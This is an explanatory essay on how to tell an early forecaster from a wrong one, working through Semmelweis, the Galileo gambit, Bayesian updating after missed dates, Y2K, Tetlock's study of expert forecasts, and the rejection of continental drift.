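# The persecuted-visionary story, and how forecasting communities tell being early from being wrong

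## Being early, being wrong, and the story of the persecuted visionary

People with minority views about science or technology often say that others ignore them now but will later admit they were right. In the full form of this story, the persecuted-visionary narrative, a person or group treats present rejection as a sign of later vindication, or as a stage on the way to it. Some people who told this story were right and others were wrong, and it is hard to tell which while the outcome is unknown. Historians of science face this problem when they study discoveries that were once scorned, and forecasters face it whenever a predicted event has not happened yet. Some people who warned early about artificial intelligence now say that events have proved them right.

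The stock example of the persecuted visionary is Ignaz Semmelweis (1818–1865), a Hungarian obstetrician. He cut deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands in chlorine, and as the story goes, his profession ignored him until after he died.

### Semmelweis and the two Vienna clinics

Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From October 1840, male medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. The clinics took turns admitting patients, mostly for 24 hours at a time, so where a woman gave birth depended largely on the day. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call this an almost random allocation, so the two groups of mothers should have been much alike. Yet the tables in Semmelweis's *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861) record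 that, from 1841 to 1846, about 10 percent of mothers died in the first clinic and about 4 percent in the second. The main cause of death was childbed fever, an infection of the blood that follows birth.

In March 1847 Semmelweis, by then an assistant in the first clinic, learned that Jakob Kolletschka, a professor of forensic medicine, had died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. The damage in Kolletschka's body matched what Semmelweis had seen in the dead mothers. Doctors and students, unlike midwives, went from dissecting corpses to examining women in labour. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors carried "cadaverous particles" on their hands, and from the middle of May he made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients.

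| Period | First clinic (doctors): deaths | Second clinic (midwives): deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1846, no chlorine washing | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| June–December 1847, washing in the first clinic | 56 of 1,841 (3.0%) | 32 of 3,306 in the whole year (1.0%) |
| 1848, washing in the first clinic all year | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

In October 1847, the examiners washed only with soap after touching a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, and eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. In response, Semmelweis extended the chlorine washing to such cases and widened his theory from corpses to any decaying organic matter.

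In the legend, the medical establishment ridicules these figures and drives Semmelweis out of Vienna and into madness, and he dies in an asylum, a martyr for handwashing. Barron Lerner, in *Searching for Semmelweis* (2014), describes how admirers built up this version. They credited Joseph Lister, the English surgeon who popularised antiseptic surgery, with a tribute to Semmelweis that Lister never made. Hungarian institutions adopted Semmelweis as a national symbol, and a 1949 novel portraying him as a tragic hero was widely read. The story persists in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*, a December 2025 article with a heading about his "overlooked advocacy".

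Historians have revised most of this story. Semmelweis himself was responsible for a good part of the silence about his work. He published nothing on childbed fever until the late 1850s, and his book came out in 1861. He had believed that he could "leave the truth to open the way for itself", as translated in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (Sinclair, 1909). Friends published for him, not always well. In December 1847 the Vienna physician Ferdinand von Hebra announced a fall in the death rate from 18 percent to 2.45 percent. But Kadar and Croft (2020) point out in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* that the 18 percent came from April and May alone. From January to March, before anyone washed in chlorine, the rate had been between 1 and 4 percent.

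Better figures soon followed. Lynøe and colleagues date the first printing of the strong 1848 results to the book of 1861, but Kadar and Croft found them in an article that Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, published in April 1849. The editors of a Paris medical journal objected to Wieger's article that deaths might have fallen after the washing began for some other reason, since epidemics of childbed fever were known to rise and fall sharply. Semmelweis's chief, Johann Klein, made the same objection. It was fair in 1850, when doctors had no statistical test for chance variation, and Semmelweis took it seriously enough to try infecting rabbits. Seven of nine showed damage like that in the dead mothers, though a second series the next summer gave ambiguous results.

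Semmelweis also claimed more than his evidence from the wards supported. Physicians of his day defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage it did, and expected it to have many causes. He came to define childbed fever as the fever that follows when the body absorbs decaying organic matter, so it had only one cause by definition. In *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, Jadraque and Carter (2017) think this claim, more than any doubt about chlorine, explains the hostility of Carl Braun, who took over Semmelweis's post in 1849. Braun listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses at number 28. But he gave that cause nearly a third of his discussion, and by his own account he kept up the washing.

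The death counts fit Braun's account. Under Semmelweis's washing regime, 142 of 6,495 women died, or 2.19 percent. Between April 1849 and the end of 1853, Braun's clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at that rate. A return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 more. Lynøe and colleagues describe the washing after Semmelweis as half-hearted and cite a death rate of 9.1 percent in 1854. Jadraque and Carter's count stops in 1853, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Deaths in the midwives' clinic also rose to about 6 percent in 1854, so the cause may have been a bad epidemic year rather than lapsed hygiene among the doctors alone.

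Semmelweis also had supporters. Hebra compared his discovery to Jenner's smallpox vaccine, and Josef Skoda, another leading Vienna professor, proposed a commission to examine the evidence. But Klein protested, the ministry stopped the commission, and Klein declined to extend Semmelweis's appointment. Scholars still dispute how far Semmelweis brought the rest of his rejection on himself. Dana Tulodziecki argues in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013) that he reasoned less well than his admirers suppose. Nicholas Kadar replies in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* that blaming the rejection on his character is itself a myth.

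All three parts of the persecuted-visionary narrative appear in the way Semmelweis and his admirers told his life. The first is a minority view. The second is rejection, which the teller treats as evidence that Semmelweis was far ahead of the doctors who opposed him. Semmelweis wrote that fate had chosen him as the "champion of the Truth", and Sinclair remarks that neglect and slights grew in his mind into persecution. The third is vindication at an open date. In the foreword to his book, which Today in Science History's *Ignaz Semmelweis Quotes* reproduces, Semmelweis took comfort that a time without childbed fever must arrive "sooner or later", perhaps after his death. None of this was evidence for his view, which rested on his tables and would have been just as well supported if everyone had liked him.

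### The Galileo gambit

Many people who tell the story have no such tables, so they rely on the rejection itself as evidence. The Galileo gambit is the fallacy of arguing that one is right because one has been rejected, as Galileo was. In *Broca's Brain* (1979), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that people laughed at Columbus and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." ScienceUpFirst's *Misinformer tactic the Galileo Gambit* compares the gambit to arguing that because Steve is tall and wears blue socks, and I am tall, I must wear blue socks.

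Many people besides cranks compare themselves to Galileo. In *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"* (2015), Maurice Finocchiaro takes up earlier work on astrologers and their like and finds that far more kinds of people use the comparison, including creationists and global-warming sceptics but also defenders of settled science and great scientists. So a listener learns little about people from hearing them make the comparison. The important question is whether ridicule can raise the probability that an idea is true, which is a matter of arithmetic.

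Suppose 10,000 people each propose an idea that contradicts their field, and 100 of the ideas are true. If experts laugh at 90 percent of the ideas, true and false alike, they laugh at 90 true ones and 8,910 false ones. Most of the visionaries, the people with true ideas, do get laughed at. But they make up only 1 percent of the 9,000 people who get laughed at, the same share as among all 10,000.

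Now give the experts a little judgement. They laugh at half of the true ideas and at 95 percent of the false ones, which makes 50 and 9,405. Among the people they laughed at, about one in 190 is right. Ridicule has roughly halved the chance. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

odds of truth after ridicule = odds before × (chance of ridicule if true ÷ chance of ridicule if false)

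The Galileo gambit works only if the fraction in brackets is greater than one, meaning that experts are more likely to laugh at a true idea than at a false one. Anyone who uses the gambit needs a reason to think so, and the usual reason is that the experts have something to lose. Lynøe and colleagues make this case for Vienna, where accepting Semmelweis's theory meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women. But a doctor with that motive would resist any theory that blamed doctors, including a mistaken one. The motive therefore brings the fraction closer to one, which makes ridicule weaker evidence against an idea but doesn't make it evidence for the idea.

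The figure of 100 true ideas in 10,000 is invented. Forecasters would call it a base rate, meaning how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, and nobody has a good one for scorned ideas. The reason is survivorship bias. People judge from the cases that lasted or won, because the others left no record. Semmelweis has a museum in the house where he was born, but nobody counts the doctor of the 1840s whose colleagues laughed at his theory of childbed fever and whose theory was wrong. In *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a physicist argues that, to an excellent approximation, the ridiculed lone genius who proves right never turns up in modern science. The only candidate he can think of is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, though he says he knows little of that history. "Never" is too strong, since the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers is another candidate. Still, people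 can name only a few cases, and they keep naming the same ones.

### Beliefs that nothing can count against

A self-sealing belief is one held so that every outcome, including failure and criticism, counts in its favour. In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman distinguish two ways of protecting a system of beliefs from evidence or criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that a believer brings in from outside the system, while an epistemic defense mechanism is part of the system's own structure. Psychoanalysis has a defense mechanism of this kind, because an analyst can attribute a patient's doubts about the theory to unconscious resistance, which the theory predicts. The flying-saucer believers of 1954 used an immunizing strategy when the flood they expected did not come and they decided that their own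 faith had prevented it.

Semmelweis himself came close to holding a self-sealing theory. If childbed fever is by definition the fever that decaying matter causes, then a death from any other cause is not childbed fever, and no case can refute the theory. One critic called the definition a verbal trick. Semmelweis also allowed that decaying matter could arise inside the mother, which let him account for deaths that washing had failed to prevent. Yet he was right that washing would cut deaths, so a view can be right about the main thing even if evidence cannot test part of it. His case rests on that claim about washing, which each month's results could have refuted.

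Groups can shield a belief from criticism more thoroughly than individuals can. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members have not heard the other side, perhaps by accident, and hearing it may be enough to change their minds. In an echo chamber, members may hear the other side daily, but they have learned to distrust everyone outside. Their leaders have told them in advance that outsiders will attack the group and what the outsiders will say, so each attack confirms the leaders' forecast and raises trust in them. But outsiders criticise nearly every minority view, sound or unsound, so correctly predicting criticism is no evidence of whether the view is true.

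Discounting critics can still be reasonable. Nobody has time to answer every objection, and everyone decides whom to trust before weighing what they say. A doctor may set aside a tobacco company's research on smoking, and an astronomer need not reply to each new proof that the earth is flat. On Nguyen's account, people inside an echo chamber may be reasoning well, given whom they have come to trust. A reason for discounting a critic is sound if it would still hold were the critic to agree. Semmelweis had such a reason for distrusting Klein, who resented the commission and had a clinic's reputation to protect. He had less reason to distrust the editorial writer in Paris, who made the same objection but had no part in Vienna's quarrels. When strangers raise the same objection as enemies, it needs an answer on its merits.

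### What a forecaster can be right or wrong about

"He was right all along" usually combines several claims. Suppose an engineer warns that corroding cables will make a bridge collapse within ten years, killing hundreds of people. She is making claims about the event, the mechanism, the date and the harm. In the strict sense, a forecaster is early if she is right that something will happen and roughly why, but wrong about when. The engineer was early if the cables give way at rush hour in year 14, since she was right about everything except the date. If instead a ship knocks down the empty bridge in year 25, she was right only about the event, so she wasn't early and the collapse doesn't support her warning about the cables.

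Semmelweis was right that handwashing would reduce deaths from childbed fever, and partly right about why. Decaying matter carries the bacteria that cause the disease, but his theory did not include bacteria. He never predicted when he would be vindicated, so his timing can't be judged right or wrong.

Forecasters attach probabilities to dates. A forecaster's median is the date by which she gives the event a 50 percent chance of having happened. If her median is 2040, she thinks the event is as likely to happen after 2040 as before it, not that it will happen in that year. If it hasn't happened by 2035, that may be what she expected.

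One such forecast is nearly impossible to grade alone, so graders look at many together. A forecaster's track record is the set of past predictions, graded against what happened. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70 percent of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70 percent likely will happen. But someone who gives every scorned idea a 1 percent chance, when 1 percent of them are true, is perfectly calibrated and still cannot pick out a single Semmelweis. Tournaments therefore use scores that also reward confident forecasts when they are right. A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in such tournaments. A person with one large claim about a distant date has no calibration to inspect, so graders can only ask what the same view implies for the next year or two and score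 those predictions.

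## What to conclude when a predicted date passes

If the ten years pass and the engineer's bridge is still standing, there are four possible explanations. She may be early, and the cables will give way in year 14. She may be wrong, because the cables are sound. Her warning may have averted the collapse, if the council took it seriously and replaced the cables in year 3. Or the town may have been lucky, if nobody repaired anything and the demolition crew found the cables almost eaten through when the council pulled the bridge down in year 11 to widen the road.

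Drivers crossing in year 10 would see the same bridge under all four explanations. An inspector could settle part of the matter by checking whether the council paid for new cables and by cutting into an old one. It is harder to tell whether the engineer was early or wrong, because only later events could prove she was early. Three of the four explanations also leave her reputation intact, so she has a motive to prefer them whatever the facts are.

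### How far belief should fall

When nobody acts on a warning, we can calculate how much a missed date should count against it. Let p be the probability, before the wait began, that the event was coming at all. The forecaster's timing distribution is how she spreads her probability over dates, assuming the event is coming. Let F be the share of that distribution that has elapsed. F is 50 percent at the median, and 90 percent at the date by which she was 90 percent sure of seeing the event if it was coming.

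Nothing has happened yet, and there are two ways this can be so. The event may be coming in the part of the distribution that is left, which had probability p(1 − F). Or it may not be coming, which had probability 1 − p, and in that case nothing was certain to have happened. The belief that it is still coming is the first figure as a share of both:

belief after waiting = p(1 − F) ÷ [p(1 − F) + (1 − p)]

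Suppose 100 engineers each warn that a different bridge will fall, and 50 of them are right. By the median date for a collapse, 25 of the 50 doomed bridges have fallen. Of the 75 bridges still standing, 25 will fall later, or 33 percent. Once 90 percent of the doomed bridges have fallen, 55 bridges are still standing, and only 5 of those, or 9 percent, will fall.

| Belief before the wait | After the median passes | After the 90 percent point passes |
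|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

A person who was 90 percent sure an event would happen can reasonably remain confident after the median predicted date passes, though this may look like stubbornness to a sceptic. But she can't reasonably stay at 90 percent. Believers and sceptics should both multiply their original odds by 1 − F, where F is the probability that the event would have happened by now if it were going to happen at all. When F reaches 90 percent, their odds should be a tenth of what they were, and a believer who hasn't lowered her confidence by then is ignoring the evidence.

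The formula assumes the forecaster's timing distribution is correct, but she may have been too sure of her dates. Suppose that of 200 warnings, 50 are right and on schedule, 50 are right but decades early, and 100 are false. By the date when 90 percent of the on-schedule collapses should have happened, 45 bridges have fallen and 155 stand. Of those 155, 5 will fall roughly on time and 50 much later, so a standing bridge has about a 35 percent chance of falling. That is down from 50 percent at the start, but the formula, which doesn't allow for slow corrosion, would give 9 percent.

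But the engineer had to allow for slow cases beforehand. If she did, her real timing distribution was wider than the schedule, only 45 percent of it had elapsed, and the formula gives the same 35 percent. If she adds them after the date has passed, she can add enough to keep her belief at whatever level she wants. So nobody can calculate how badly a forecaster has missed if she gave only a single date, with no spread around it.

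### Why "sooner than ever" can be honest

Forecasters whose date has passed often say that the event is now closer than ever. The arithmetic sometimes supports them, even though this sounds like an excuse. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) explains why with the example of a lost letter. An assistant puts 80 percent of letters in a desk with eight drawers and leaves the other 20 percent somewhere else. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. You open the drawers one by one and find nothing.

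| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The letter can be treated as equally likely to be in any of ten places, eight of them drawers and two outside the desk. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, three places are left, and one of them is the last drawer. The chance that the letter is in the next drawer has risen from 1/10 to 1/3, while the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen from 8/10 to 1/3. The falling column follows the formula from the bridges, with F equal to the share of drawers already opened. Together, the two columns make up what Falk and her colleagues call the hope function, with the falling column for the long run and the rising one for the short run.

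Waiting works the same way as searching. In their other problem, a tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 at night in a city where 60 percent of routes still run. If her route is one of them, the bus will come in the next half hour. By 11:55 the chance that it will come at all has dropped from 60 percent to 20, but the chance that it will come in the next five minutes has doubled from 10 percent to 20.

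People find this very hard. Of the 61 students who tried the two problems, none got the numbers right, and only 12 recognized that the long-run chance falls while the short-run chance rises. The most common mistake was to hold one of the two chances fixed. Some students insisted that the letter was 80 percent likely to be in the desk no matter how many drawers had turned out to be empty. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, one third of a new group of students solved it. These students all went on to try the bus problem, and all got it wrong.

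When a predicted date passes, a forecaster can say in good faith that the event is more likely in the coming year than it was in any earlier year, and also that she is less sure it will ever happen. Giving only the first half misleads people. The first half also depends on her forecast having a final year, by which the event must happen if it is going to happen at all. Suppose instead she thinks that the event, if it is coming, has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year until it does. Then there is no final year, and her estimate for the next year should fall a little every year as her doubt grows. If her forecast does have a final year and it passes without the event, the forecast leaves no chance that the event is still coming. Forecasters who repeatedly postpone their date are adding years to the original forecast.

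### Milestones on the way

All these sums use only the fact that the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who has a mechanism in mind can usually also name earlier signs to check. If the cables are corroding fast enough to fail by year 10, inspectors should be finding snapped wires in year 5. Suppose the probability that they find some is 80 percent if she is right and 10 percent if she is wrong, since old cables lose an occasional wire anyway. Starting from 50 percent, belief that she is right should rise to 89 percent if they find snapped wires and fall to 18 percent if they don't.

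If an engineer predicted snapped wires and they turned up in year 5, she can miss her 90 percent point and still leave a listener about 44 percent confident that she is right. Without that milestone, the same miss would leave him at 9 percent. A milestone justifies this patience only if it would be unlikely were she wrong. If her critics also expected snapped wires, finding them is no evidence for either side.

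Milestones are also useful because there can be many of them. People expected the Y2K computer bug to cause many separate failures, for example, and some of those should have come before the main date.

### The Y2K bug and warnings that defeat themselves

To save storage, early programmers wrote the year with two digits, so that 1998 became 98. A computer might therefore read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s consultants and governments were warning of failures in payrolls, power stations and lifts, and a minority expected the end of modern society. Organisations checked and rewrote their code, at a cost of around US$300 billion according to The Conversation. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) gives an upper estimate of US$500 billion. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* lists a US spy satellite that was out for a few days,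 and little else of significance.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist and one of the sceptics, argues that the milestones in 1999 had already shown what to expect in 2000. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year then and because software often processes future dates. On that estimate, 2000 would have about twice as many failures as 1999. But nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio gave no reason to expect any in 2000. The inference is stronger than it would be for a single event. If the bug had been due to cause ten independent critical failures, each with a 35 percent chance of falling in 1999, the chance that all ten would miss that year was about 1 percent. Repairs during 1999 weaken the argument somewhat, though some of the organisations that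 got through their financial rollover were poorly prepared.

Most people who had worked on the problem drew the opposite conclusion. They thought their repairs had prevented the disaster. When a warning leads people to remove the danger, the forecast fails, which is a good outcome but looks just like a false alarm. People who repaired their systems therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet New Year about whether the bug was dangerous. If repairs work 95 percent of the time, the calm was 95 percent likely if the bug was dangerous and certain if it was harmless, so a person who began at 50 percent should end at 49. Quiggin points out that officials knew in advance that they could credit any calm to the repair work, whereas an official who recommended waiting would take the blame for whatever broke. That made it safer for each of them to recommend the full programme.

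Evidence that preparation averted a disaster has to come from people who didn't prepare. People warning about Y2K helped by saying beforehand where disaster would strike. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head thought that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of eastern Europe ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British body, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to keep away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments made plans to withdraw embassy staff. These countries came through about as well as everyone else, as did small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

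Defenders of the repairs have given several explanations for this. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping with failures. A news report from that January, reposted by the Cult Education Institute, says that many countries had worked harder in the last few months than outsiders knew, with help from countries that had started early. It also says that the assessments of their readiness were based on little data. The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion thought that small firms had fixed their faults quickly and told nobody. In surveys before the rollover, over 70 percent of companies had reported glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

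Some of these replies have merit. Nobody assigned countries at random to prepare or not, as the Vienna clinics nearly did with mothers, and a country with few computers has both less to fix and less reason to fix it. But Quiggin answers that this can't explain Italy, which had many computers, and that under the standard account, places still running old machines and code should have had the worst trouble. Borrowing other countries' fixes is hard to reconcile with the claim that every device needed its own check, and if borrowing did work, Australia could have done it too. As for the small firms, fixing faults quickly when they appear is the cheap policy he had recommended for most systems.

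The other way to defend the warning is to say that those who ignored it were lucky. The subtitle of the CFO's article calls companies that skipped the work "plain lucky". Luck may explain why one unprepared company escaped, but it is a poor explanation for thousands escaping. If each unprepared organisation had a 20 percent chance of serious failure, and their risks were independent, the chance that fifty of them would all escape was about 1 in 70,000.

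The "averted" explanation does hold up for particular systems. Quiggin revisited the affair twenty-five years later in *Y2K*, and programmers replied in the comments. One had worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s and had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Another remembered setting the clocks forward on test copies of payment systems to see what would happen. This is better evidence than any comparison of countries, because a tester who runs an unrepaired copy into the year 2000 can watch it fail. In *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand column of January 2000, Rankin cites The Gambia, which had major problems on the night, as proof that the bug was real. The example does prove that, but it doesn't prove that Italy had been in danger.

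People who speak of "the Y2K warning" are mixing several forecasts. The forecast that unrepaired accounting and payment systems would go wrong was right, and programmers averted much of the harm. The forecast that chips in lifts and power stations would bring down society was wrong, because almost none of those chips were designed to depend on the date. No government seriously tried to find out how much of the money went on each problem. In Quiggin's later account, hardly anyone has changed their mind. The programmers still regard the work as a success and the sceptics still regard it as a waste. A few of those who had expected collapse adopted the self-sealing belief that it had happened and the authorities were hiding it.

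### What experts do when their forecasts fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest study of how forecasters behave after a prediction fails. According to the journalist David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), Tetlock sat on a committee about Soviet intentions in the 1980s and noticed that eminent experts contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. He decided to collect predictions and check them, which he did for about 20 years, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

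Tetlock recruited 284 people who forecast political or economic events as part of their work, with more than 12 years' experience on average. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each one was. Tetlock then scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. Accounts of the study give its size as about 28,000 predictions or as 82,361 probability estimates, and the two roughly agree if most predictions covered three outcomes.

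*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. The experts were also overconfident. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that predictions they were 90 percent sure of came true about 70 percent of the time.

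This is often overstated as "experts know nothing". In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that the experts easily outdid a group of Berkeley undergraduates. He also relays the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so the experts got no credit for knowing that the economy won't grow by a million percent. Comparing the experts with the "more of the same" rule is fairer, and they still did worse than the rule.

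Neither years of experience nor political views made a difference to accuracy. Optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock. Style of thinking did matter. Tetlock divided forecasters into foxes and hedgehogs, labels he borrowed from Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a fragment of Greek verse in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs had one grand theory, applied it everywhere and liked words such as "certain" and "impossible". Foxes drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and often said "however". Foxes scored better on both measures. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a review, reports that hedgehogs did worse inside their own fields than outside them, and that the political extremists among them did worst.

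The persecuted visionary is almost always a hedgehog. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be over-represented on a list of the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, though they were less accurate overall. People who make bold claims are bound to have some of the most striking successes, and survivorship bias hides their misses. Foxes erred when Tetlock asked experts to break a question, such as whether Canada would split up, into many detailed scenarios. Their probabilities added up to more than 2, when they should have added up to 1. Anyone who lists all the ways a failed forecast might still come true can overestimate its chances in the same way.

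Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their beliefs when events surprised them. He used Bayes' theorem and the odds each expert had stated in advance to calculate how much the expert should shift. Foxes shifted by about 59 percent of that amount and hedgehogs by about 19 percent, and in some exercises hedgehogs shifted the wrong way. In the bridge example, passing the median should lower a belief of 50 percent to 33, but a typical fox would stop at about 40 and a typical hedgehog at about 47.

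Many experts defended themselves instead of changing their views. Tetlock catalogued the defences, and the table lists the main ones with the kind of evidence that would justify each.

| Defence | What the forecaster claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Just off on timing" | The event is still coming | A timing distribution, published beforehand, with a good part left to run, and milestones met |
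| "Almost right" | The event very nearly happened | Records of how near it came, from people with no stake in the forecast |
| Bad luck | The odds were sound and the unlikely thing happened | Good calibration over many other forecasts |
| "I made the right mistake" | It was safer to err on this side | A statement beforehand that the forecast was a precaution |
| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody could have known | Equal modesty before the failure |

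Forecasters who say they were "just off on timing" are claiming to have been early. Saying they were "almost right" is close to claiming a lucky escape, except that the forecaster was the unlucky one. For example, some experts predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would grow more authoritarian over the next five years. After it lost power, they pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had nearly succeeded. Some who had expected white minority rule to last in South Africa said it would have lasted if Mandela and de Klerk had not happened to be in charge at the same time.

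These defences aren't silly. The coup did take place, and how close it came is a fair question. Tetlock granted that each defence is logically respectable and that some experts were probably right to use it. One can't tell whether a single excuse is honest, but one can learn something from whether people excuse others as readily as themselves. Collins reports that experts commonly called their own failed predictions near misses, but almost none asked for the same allowance for somebody else who had missed, although the reasoning would apply equally to their rivals.

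The same lopsidedness appeared when Tetlock asked historians and analysts about the past. He suggested to them that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept bombing the airfields. Those who believed that other states always combine to stop a would-be conqueror tended to dismiss this, usually by saying it would have made no difference in the end. So people rejected close calls that threatened their theory, while forecasters who had just missed readily accepted them. The most confident experts also used the defences most. Those who relied on them heavily tended to keep their confidence, while mistaken experts who didn't lowered theirs.

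Tetlock tested the excuses by adjusting the scoring to give credit for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side, and the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes. Some of them then argued that the questions had been too short-term, and that their view of the deep trends would eventually prove correct. A few may yet turn out to have been early. But the hedgehogs came from all over the political spectrum and expected incompatible things, so most of them can't have been early.

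## Scientists rejected by their field: continental drift, stomach ulcers and cold fusion

Tetlock's experts mostly had to wait for events to show whether they were right. A scientist with an unpopular idea is often better off, because others can test it whatever the field thinks of the scientist. Even so, geologists took about half a century to accept continental drift, and doctors took about twelve years to accept that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. Most physicists dismissed cold fusion within months of hearing about it in 1989 and have not changed their minds since.

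### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. Mapmakers had noticed centuries earlier that the coasts on either side of the Atlantic would fit together. Geologists had found similar rocks and fossils on continents that are now far apart. In the 1870s, geologists working in Africa and India had already concluded from plant and reptile fossils that those lands and Australia had once been connected (O'Hara, 2018, *Continental Drift*).

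The usual explanation for the shared fossils was that land between the continents had sunk. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess thought that as the Earth cooled and shrank, its crust wrinkled into mountains, like the skin of a drying apple, and parts of it collapsed to form ocean floors. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes describes in *Continental Drift* how this theory failed in the early twentieth century. The folds in the Alps and the Appalachians implied far more shrinking than cooling could cause, and physicists found that radioactivity heats the Earth from within. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, so a continent could not sink and become sea floor. Wegener proposed instead that the continents had once been joined and had moved sideways, which explained the fossils without any sunken land.

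The best argument of Wegener's critics was that nothing could push a continent across the globe. Wegener suggested two forces, a slight push toward the equator from the Earth's spin and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated in the 1920s that these were far too weak. He argued that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would stop the Earth turning within about a year.

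Wegener also gave rates of drift, which others could check. From longitudes that expeditions measured in Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907, he inferred that the island had moved west by about 9 metres a year in the first interval and 32 metres a year in the second. Continents move at 3 to 10 centimetres a year on average, so the second figure was hundreds of times too high. The early expeditions' errors in longitude were about as large as the movement he was looking for. Later measurements by radio found no drift of that size, so his prediction failed. Geologists who became less confident in drift as a result were reasoning well, even though the theory was true.

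Textbooks usually say that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism. Oreskes calls this false, because respected scientists proposed several. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly thought that radioactive heat periodically melts the layer beneath the continents, freeing them to move. Arthur Holmes in Britain argued that the same heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust. The currents rise at the mid-ocean ridges, sink at the ocean trenches and carry the continents along. Many geologists read and cited Holmes at the time, and his account is close to what geologists now believe. He couldn't detect the currents, so a sceptic could still call the idea speculative. But Jeffreys's calculation applied only to Wegener's forces, and American opposition continued after Holmes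 had offered a better mechanism.

Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, contrasts American geologists, who called the theory "unscientific", with their more receptive European colleagues. She gives several reasons for the difference. The Americans believed that a good researcher weighs several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have picked one and then looked for support. Drift was also incompatible with their account of how continents float, which predicted gravity across the United States very precisely. And they used the present to interpret the past, inferring a tropical climate from tropical fossils, for example, which would be much harder if continents had moved between climates. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, so they weren't working on the questions that drift answered.

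Many historians also think that a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists turned the country against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift at length. It also argues that the papers against Wegener were too weak to justify rejecting every version of the idea. In 1933 two American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, proposed that narrow land bridges like Panama had once linked the continents and then sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but the idea was popular. O'Hara quotes Willis calling drift "a fairytale" in 1944. Doubting drift was reasonable then, but Willis was much more certain than his evidence justified.

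Most of the evidence that changed minds came from physicists and surveys of the sea floor. In the 1950s British physicists studied the magnetism that old rocks keep from the time they formed, and found that either the continents or the magnetic poles had moved. Comparisons of rocks from India and Australia suggested that the continents had moved. The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of currents in the mantle and proposed that new sea floor forms at the mid-ocean ridges and spreads outward.

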